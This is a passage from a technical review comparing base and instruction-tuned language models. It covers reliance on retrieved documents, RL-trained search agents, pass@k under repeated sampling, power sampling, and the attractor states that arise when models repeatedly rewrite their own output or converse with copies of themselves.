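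Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, followed models through instruction tuning and tested them on documents that contradicted the models' knowledge. Reliance on the documents first rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They saw this in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with three fine-tuning datasets. In Llama 2 7B, reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, so the tuned model still relied on the documents slightly more than the base model did.

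They explain the rise and fall by the order in which a model learns different kinds of examples. Early on, examples that cannot be answered without the document have the highest loss, so training pushes attention towards documents. Once the model can handle those, it can reduce the remaining loss by using facts already stored in its weights on examples where the document is redundant, and attention moves away from documents again.

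Goyal and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Reliance on the context still fell when they removed any overlap between the training and test facts, so the model was not just memorising answers. It also fell when every training example came with a context, so a shortage of such examples was not the cause. On this account, the fall depends on whether the training contexts contain information the model hasn't already learned. Adding training examples with altered facts helped, but only on tasks of the same type.

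Training can make a model rely more or less on retrieved text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they were given and less on knowledge stored in their weights. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that teaches a model to resist false documents. Qwen2.5-7B answered 13% of questions correctly when the document was false. After training in which half the documents were false, this rose to 27% with an ordinary method and 44% with the new one. Accuracy with correct documents also rose, from 66% to 78% with the ordinary method and 75% with the new one.

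The paper argues that the model learns to recognise unreliable documents rather than just how often documents are wrong, because the new method still helped when only 1% of training documents were wrong. But the new method then reached only 17%, compared with 14% for the ordinary method, so the proportion of wrong documents in training matters a great deal.

### Why studies disagree

Results on tuned models alone vary just as much. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that such studies put models in different situations. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in a real passage, leaving details that still fitted the original name,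 whereas Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

The framework covers three situations. In the first, the model sees a document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model answers before it sees the document, and the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the fact. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use.

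Jeripity Venkata tested five tuned models on questions such as who directed a certain film, each with a one-sentence false statement. There were 450 questions for the first two situations and 100 for the third. The models gave the false answer at these rates:

| Model | Document and question | After its own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
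| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The instruction had the largest effect. Familiarity with the subject also mattered once a model had committed to an answer. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false answer for 85% of obscure subjects but only 54% of famous ones. At least some models resisted the document more when their earlier answer appeared in their own turn than when the prompt reported it. GPT-5.5 followed the document 84% of the time when the answer was in its own turn and 98% when the prompt told it what it had said. This resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in models' confidence.

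These rates overstate how readily a document overrides what models learned in training, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without one. On many of the other questions, they may have had no strongly preferred answer to override.

Pandere and colleagues' short prompts and the 450 questions in the first column both belong to the framework's first situation, and both used a single bare false sentence. Yet the small tuned models followed it 22% to 37% of the time and the large ones 85% to 99%. The quality of the document can't explain this gap. The models differ in size, the facts in familiarity, and the prompts in format. Jeripity Venkata put a question after the false sentence, which makes the task look like a reading exercise, where the right answer is whatever the text says. The long passages that the small models did follow also ended in a question.

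So the question may matter more than the supporting evidence. Researchers could easily check this by adding a question to the short prompts and rerunning the same matched pairs. Including a base model in the rerun would also teach them something about tuning, since all five models in the table are tuned and the framework has not yet been tried on a base model.

### Learning to search

All of these models were given their documents. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Developers often train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, and can start from either a base model or a tuned one.

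Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, did both with Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their method, MultiSearch, has the model write three queries at a time and then summarise the useful parts of the results. The main reward measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one:

reward = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the correct answer)

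If the model answers "Palm Sunday in April" and the correct answer is "Palm Sunday", the reward is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. If the final answer earns any reward, the model gets another 0.1 for averaging more than two queries per step and 0.1 if its summaries contain the correct answer.

The tuned starting point did better early in training, as one would expect from a model that already follows instructions. The base model gradually caught up and finished level or slightly ahead. The final scores, as the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven question sets, are shown below with those of Search-R1, an earlier method that writes one query at a time:

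| Method | 3B, base start | 3B, tuned start | 7B, base start | 7B, tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSearch | 42.2 | 41.6 | 44.5 | 42.2 |
| Search-R1 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 39.6 |

With Search-R1, starting from the tuned model gave higher scores at both sizes, and by a wider margin than the base model's lead with MultiSearch. With AutoRefine, another method in the same comparison, starting from the base model gave the higher score at 7B (43.4 against 39.7). So the better starting point depends on the training method. A lead of 0.6 points at 3B is too small to mean much, because Liu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs.

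This comparison is fairer to tuned models than Cuconasu and colleagues' in two ways. Both versions learned in training to put a short answer in a marked place, so neither lost points for wordiness. They also had no instruction to decline to answer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier instruction tuning makes a model less adaptable to a new kind of task. This could be because tuning reduces the variety of the model's attempts. Their algorithm samples five attempts at each question and rewards each one relative to the other four, so five equally good attempts provide no training signal. A tuned model that searches in much the same way every time would produce such groups more often. Nobody has tested this explanation in this setting, and it would not explain why starting from the tuned model worked better with Search-R1.

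## Does asking the same question many times help base and tuned models equally?

Asking a model the same question many times helps little if it keeps giving the same answer. Tuned models usually answer more accurately than their base models but with less variety, so they may do better on the first attempt but worse when both models get hundreds. Researchers have argued since 2025 about how often this happens. They mostly test it on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the answers.

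### Checking answers and counting votes

*Repeated sampling* means drawing many independent answers to one prompt. With a reliable checker, one correct answer is enough. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

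pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of choices of k answers that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45. Putting p = 2/16 into the first formula gives 0.41, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark score is the average of the estimates over all problems.

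Without a checker, a program can use *majority voting*, which picks the most common answer. If a model is right 30% of the time, voting picks the right answer when the model's mistakes are scattered, but the wrong one when 40% of its answers are the same mistake.

### How the curves can cross

Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.1. A tuned model solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.95 and never solves the rest. Their scores are:

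| Attempts | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 71.8% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70.0% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at the twelfth attempt. Under majority voting, it might never overtake it, because any wrong answer it gives more than 10% of the time would tend to get more votes than the right one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led at small k and the base models overtook them at larger k. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate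 training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. They saw the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures, although the starting models in those tests were already tuned. By contrast, a distilled model, which is fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

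*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives figures for a newer matched pair, Qwen3 4B, on 120 AIME competition problems:

| Attempts | Base | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Asking the same question up to 64 times helps both models about equally, and the base model catches up only with more attempts. Majority voting also helped them equally. In another run on the same problems, voting over 16 answers raised accuracy from 10.0% to 16.7% for the base model and from 19.3% to 25.8% for the trained one.

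### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a high pass@k in mathematics by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is much harder in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

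Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with DAPO over repeated attempts when only the final answer had to be correct. The paper also applied a stricter rule that required correct reasoning, which an 8-billion-parameter model judged several times. Under that rule, DAPO stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It had no clear advantage on MATH-500 or AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and none on Minerva.

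This is good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates the ability of base models on hard problems with short answers, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge that rejects untidy but valid reasoning would penalise the base model more, and one that occasionally accepts bad reasoning has 1,024 chances to do so. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but only on selected problems.

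They also prove that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning if it leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly, and 90% of those get the right answer, compared with 30% of the others. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.42. Sound attempts average 0.48 above that and flawed ones 0.12 below. Training then makes sound reasoning more common where it already occurs, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim.

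### Which crossings are real?

Another reply is that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. ProRL (2025) therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of task. Yang (2026) tested that model and several others in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*.

Yang accepts a crossing only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, with a margin of error that covers the whole curve. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for the number of models tested. Four of the nine were part of Yue and colleagues' main evidence. But these tests often had little chance of detecting a small loss, so they don't show that the crossings were false.

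The token limit matters because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. DeepScaleR's curve did not cross the starting model's at a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and 12% of DeepScaleR's. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but within the margin of error. At 32,000, where few answers were cut off, the crossing was statistically supported.

Yang then ran four models with the 32,000-token limit on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. The trained models' leads over their starting models, in percentage points, were:

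| Model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason 7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Longer training therefore did not prevent a loss on these problems, although it may have helped on other kinds of task. The two 1.5B models were trained from one starting model and the two 7B models from another. Both starting models had already been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, so they were not base models.

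In a more controlled test, Yang started from a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and trained four versions with reinforcement learning and one with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions. Yang then tested them on 3,000 new problems. The reinforcement-trained versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, a gap that could be chance. The fine-tuned version gained about half as much as they did on the first attempt, but was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at 4,096. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation, since reference solutions can contain methods that the model would rarely use.

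### Why training on correct answers can lose some of them

ProRL's 2.1-point loss combines some gains with larger losses. It solved 11 problems that its starting model never solved in 128 attempts, but never solved 33 that its starting model did. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 1-in-128 success rate fails 128 times in a row about 37% of the time. Others are far too large to be chance. The starting model solved two AIME problems 14 times each, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

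On the 33 lost problems, a single wrong answer made up more than half of ProRL's responses on average. Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine problems it had persistently failed in an earlier test. ProRL still finished only 17% of its attempts correctly.

If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β) on every problem, so it would not produce such losses. They must therefore come from the training process, in which one network learns from all the problems at once.

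Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, models this as a choice among strategies that many problems share. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves the other 20%, and a base model uses each one half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@64 is almost 100%. If training makes the model use A 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% but pass@64 falls to about 89%. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

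Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a language model can solve. Liu's theoretical model assumes this from the start, because its strategies are fixed and training only changes how often the network uses them. It shows how losses can arise, but it can't be used to determine whether training ever improves a strategy or produces a new one.

Chance in training may contribute to the losses. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and training samples eight attempts at a time, two-thirds of those batches contain no correct answer to reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to borderline problems like this, where training settles on a wrong answer before sampling the rare right one.

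The gains on the first attempt don't seem to require the losses over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues generated text with the Qwen3 base model, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid scored 19.0% on the first attempt, close to the trained model's 19.8%, and 67.5% with 256 attempts, compared with the trained model's 61.4%. It has to run both models at every step, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a product.

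### Sharper sampling from a base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a different sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of individual tokens, while power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, and the results can differ. Suppose a model can give one answer that begins with "a", with probability 0.4, or three that begin with "b", with probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so after rescaling the model begins with "b" 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead gives 0.16 for "a" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "b", so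 the model is more likely to begin with "a". Power sampling therefore favours a token that leads to one likely answer over a token that leads to many less likely ones.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates. It writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the base model finds each version. It repeats this ten times per block. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the accuracy was:

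| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Low temperature alone produced most of the improvement. Power sampling added a few more points and, on MATH500, kept the base model's pass@k at large k. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy.

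Power sampling was much less effective on harder problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, Qwen3 4B Base scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 9.6% with power sampling. It scored 16.7% when it always took the most likely token, and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening therefore seems to explain much of the gain on problems that a base model often solves, but not on those where its most likely answer is usually wrong.

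### Does the choice of divergence matter?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the losses on the usual reverse KL penalty, or on having no penalty at all. They propose a forward KL penalty, which averages over the starting model's answers, or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already tuned model, to write database queries for a benchmark called Bird, and also tested it on another, Spider:

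| Penalty | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| None | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |

On Bird, reverse KL preserved as much as forward KL, so the direction of the KL can't be the main cause of the loss there. The new penalties did help on Spider, but they applied only to problems the model already solved at least six times out of eight, and they used the model's own correct answers. This amounts to rehearsing those answers, which may matter as much as the choice of divergence. Results for the ordinary penalty also conflict. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

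### What one answer per prompt can measure

A model that always solves the same half of the problems and a model that solves every problem half the time both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts and a checker, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. Single-answer accuracy measures reliability, which matters to someone who reads only one reply, but it is a poor guide to which problems a model can solve. On GSM8K, for example, Think is far more accurate than the Olmo 3 base model when each gives one answer, but with 16 attempts every version that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved between 94% and 97% of the problems.

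A developer whose program can test each answer should therefore compare models at the number of attempts it can run, and a developer without a checker should compare them under majority voting. Developers should choose sampling settings just as carefully, since lowering the temperature alone raised one base model's MATH500 score by 19 points.

For comparisons at large k, Yang recommends testing more problems rather than sampling more answers to each. In simulations based on DeepScaleR, spreading about a million answers over 4,000 problems detected the loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% when spreading the same number of answers over 1,000 problems.

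## What happens when a model is prompted repeatedly with its own output?

When each answer goes into the next prompt, a tendency too slight to notice in one answer can dominate the output after fifty rounds. Researchers have observed this in paraphrases, stories, computer programs and conversations, but almost always with tuned models.

### How a small bias accumulates

In the simplest loop, the model sees a fixed instruction and the latest text, and nothing from earlier rounds. Each text then depends only on the one before it, which makes the sequence a *Markov chain*. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, write it as

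textₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | textₜ)

where the model, the instruction and the sampling settings together determine P and stay the same throughout.

Suppose there are only two kinds of text, cheerful (A) and gloomy (B). The model keeps a cheerful text cheerful 90% of the time and turns a gloomy one cheerful 30% of the time. If a share p of the texts are cheerful now, the share after the next rewrite is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

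Starting from 50%, the share rises to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, and levels off at 75%. In general, if A stays A with probability a and B becomes A with probability b, the share of A ends at

b / (b + 1 − a)

If a rises from 0.9 to 0.99, 64.5% of the texts are cheerful after one rewrite instead of 60%, a difference that a small test could easily miss. In the long run, the share is about 97% instead of 75%, because cheerful texts turn gloomy a tenth as often.

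The 97% is an average over many chains. Each chain keeps switching between cheerful stretches of about 100 texts and gloomy ones of about three.

Not every chain settles in this way. If some texts can never lead to certain others, the outcome depends on the starting text. If text A always becomes text B and B always becomes A, the chain alternates forever. Under greedy decoding, the same text always produces the same successor, so once a text recurs, the chain repeats from there. When texts have a maximum length, a recurrence is inevitable, so the chain ends in a fixed text or a repeating cycle.

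Geng and colleagues had four tuned models rephrase 450 sentences from book, film and news text 50 times each, with each output becoming the next input. With greedy decoding, the outputs typically began repeating after a few steps. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 delayed the repeats and produced many more distinct sentences. Under sampling, whole paragraphs seldom recurred word for word, but their individual sentences often did.

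### Prompting is not retraining

Retraining on model output differs from repeated prompting because it changes the weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied retraining in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, using the base models of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. When they did not filter the passages, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

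Unlike retraining, a prompting loop has no lasting effect on the model, which behaves as before once someone starts a new conversation. Retraining a model on its predecessor's output doesn't always magnify a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or belief and fine-tuned each successor on the previous model's output. The traits mostly faded or stayed constant, both with supervised fine-tuning of tuned models and with base models trained on synthetic documents. Results from one kind of loop therefore don't reliably predict results from the other.

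### A telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line and compare the last version with the first. They used six tuned models and 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. In each chain, they repeatedly told a model to do one of three tasks, which were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and each output became the next input. They ran five 50-step chains for every combination of model, task and text.

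They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty. To find out where a property was heading, they fitted a straight line to its values at the start and the end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If a second chain of 50 steps began where the first one stopped, the same line would apply again. As long as s lies between −1 and 1, repeating this leads to a fixed value, the attractor:

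position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66 after one chain and 0.564 after two, and approaches 0.5 with further chains. The cheerful and gloomy texts follow a line of the same form, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.6 for each rewrite, so their attractor is 0.75.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties. It was also strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. For example, when GPT-3.5 started from an angry message to a former friend and rephrased it for 50 rounds, the message still broke off the friendship. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration from the text, it had become praise of authentic relationships, and after 50 rounds of continuing it, a eulogy for a dear friend.

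The ranking of models after one step could also reverse after repeated steps. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first rewrite, but Llama's was much less toxic by the ninth.

A slope of zero gives the maximum strength score of 1, but it shows only that the final value doesn't depend on the initial one. Texts that changed at random until they had lost all trace of their origins would also have a slope of zero, though they would be as varied as before. A further limitation is that a straight line allows only one attractor. The positivity of the two Llama models' texts split into two clusters, so the attractor's estimated position could fall between them, where few texts end up. The distributions that Perez and colleagues plotted are better evidence of convergence than the score, and for toxicity they narrow quickly to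 a peak near zero.

### Why paraphrases go back and forth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that models asked to paraphrase repeatedly often end up alternating between two phrasings. They had eight tuned models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then returned to "serves as a safeguard".

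Their *2-periodicity* score compares each text with the one two steps earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A high score doesn't prove that a text alternates, because a text that has stopped changing also scores 1. But comparing every pair of steps showed that the texts did alternate, since even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differed.

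Wang and colleagues argue that the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that if one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true. The prompt requires new wording, so the model can't repeat its input, and the most likely alternative is often the text that its input paraphrased. To test this, they tried other reversible tasks on longer texts. Translation there and back scored 0.87, polishing 0.86, clarifying 0.83 and rewriting informal text formally 0.65, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. These results fit the explanation, but a polished text may also score highly because little remains to polish.

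The cycles persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. One reason may be that, for each paraphrase, the program generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which removes much of the randomness that sampling adds. Geng and colleagues, who sampled one version at a time, saw many more distinct texts.

Over successive rounds, each new paraphrase became easier for the models to predict from the previous one, and the previous one became easier to recover from the new one. The ten candidates also became more alike. The chains were moving towards text that the models predict with confidence, much as tuned models are most confident on text they have written themselves.

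### Rewriting programs

Some systems improve software by having a language model propose changes and keeping the programs that perform best. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) left out the selection step to see where the changes lead on their own. They gave a model a short program that steers an agent around a grid and told it to return one altered version, which became its next input. They repeated this for 300 steps at a temperature of 1. The main test used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs.

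The researchers recorded each program's exact text and its *skeleton*, which keeps the control flow and drops the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right" have the same skeleton. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led to a skeleton that had already appeared, so at most about 20 of the 300 steps in each of these chains produced a new one. The models mostly kept a skeleton they had already used and swapped one direction or action for another.

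The small programming language can't fully explain the convergence, because a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code did not converge comparably in the same language. But that method may also make larger changes at each step than a model asked for one variant, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model's preferences from the effect of edit size. Real systems also select programs and often take steps to preserve variety, whereas these chains were designed without either.

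### Loops meant to improve an answer

People often feed a model's answer back to it to get a better one. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) cites the example of Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a method in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and uses the criticism to revise it, then repeats the criticism and revision.

The two-state chain shows when such a loop can help. Let A be a right answer and B a wrong one. Suppose each revision preserves 95% of right answers and corrects 10% of wrong ones. Accuracy then ends at

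0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 67%

A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves to 52.5% after one revision and keeps improving with further revisions. A model that starts at 90% falls to 86.5%, even though each revision corrects wrong answers at twice the rate at which it spoils right ones, because it has nine right answers for every wrong one. Revision therefore helps an accurate model only if the model very rarely changes right answers to wrong ones.

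If an outside program can test each answer and stop the loop when one passes, right answers always stay right. Accuracy then approaches 100% as long as the model has some chance of correcting every mistake. If that chance is 10% per revision, the model repairs about 90% of the wrong answers in 22 rounds. Real rates would not stay constant, since a model is likely to correct its easy mistakes early and may repeat a hard one indefinitely.

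Without a test, the model has to judge its own work. Stroganov notes that earlier research found that language models favour their own output when they act as judges. This bias would make a model keep more of its answers, both wrong and right, so it could stop repeated prompting from improving the answers without lowering accuracy. Tuned models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turn, which could have the same effect.

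A model in a loop can also stop changing its answer before the answer is good. Gurkan and colleagues describe earlier work by Peitek and others, in which models repeatedly revised code to make it more readable. The models made large changes in the first rounds and small ones later, and with some prompts the code moved among a few versions without settling. This pattern shows that the model has run out of likely edits, but judging whether the final version is better requires a separate measure of quality.

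### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov applied self-improvement to system prompts by having models rewrite their own. Each run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it and wrote a note for the next round or ended the run. Six tuned models were each run three times under three conditions: no assigned goal, a goal of making itself happier, and a goal of making itself better. The 54 runs were normally limited to 20 rounds.

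Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended all 18 of their runs themselves, Opus usually within three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o ended only one of its nine. Stroganov extended another GPT-4o run by hand, and the model was still adding material, such as frameworks for calming a crisis, after about 100 rounds. xAI's Grok-4 ended runs when it had no goal or was seeking happiness, but not when it was trying to improve. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept switching between elaborate personas.

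Stroganov concludes that the model matters more than the goal. The contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but three runs per combination are too few to reveal much about smaller differences. Whether a run ends is also a poor guide to whether it has reached an attractor, since a model can stop after one round because it judges further rounds unnecessary, or keep editing a prompt whose content has hardly changed. The companies' tuning may have produced these behaviours, but outsiders can't check this without base versions of the models, which they don't have.

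Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through many rounds. Stroganov acknowledges that a model using these prompts may not act as they describe.

### Two copies in conversation

When a model talks to a copy of itself, each reply depends on the whole conversation so far. The transcript keeps growing, so the conversation never returns to exactly the same state, but its topics and phrases can still converge.

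Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, each 30 turns long. They typically began with greetings, turned to the nature of consciousness, and ended in thanks, spiritual language and near-silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not trained the model to behave this way. The same pattern appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

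Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he had expected such conversations to need much more steering.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to Claude's slight bias towards talk of consciousness and bliss, which grows as each copy builds on the other's words. The arithmetic of the two-state chain makes this plausible. Researchers could test it by stopping conversations at random points, measuring how often the next reply becomes more or less spiritual, and checking whether those rates predict the final outcome.

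The fixed conversation length probably contributed too. When Anthropic allowed the models to end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not yet reached the spiritual stage. If two copies have already said goodbye and must produce 20 more turns, they have few natural replies left.

The attractor also changed from one Claude model to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of figures that Anthropic published later, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model:

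| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier report, since a conversation can mention consciousness many times and still be mainly about something else. According to *Section 7*, from the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of comments about the conversation itself, and bliss was no longer the usual ending.

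### Other models and other partners

Other companies' models drift in different directions. An Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, reports 30-turn conversations started from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures, while Grok moved towards mystical wordplay and endless farewells. When told not to use frameworks, code or structured plans, GPT-5.2 still built a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When it was also given a specific subject, climbing, it stayed on topic but analysed it in much the same mechanical style.

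Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied debates of 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted the final replies to embeddings, removed the effect of the topic, and asked whether each model's debates with itself ended in a region of their own. Their main score is

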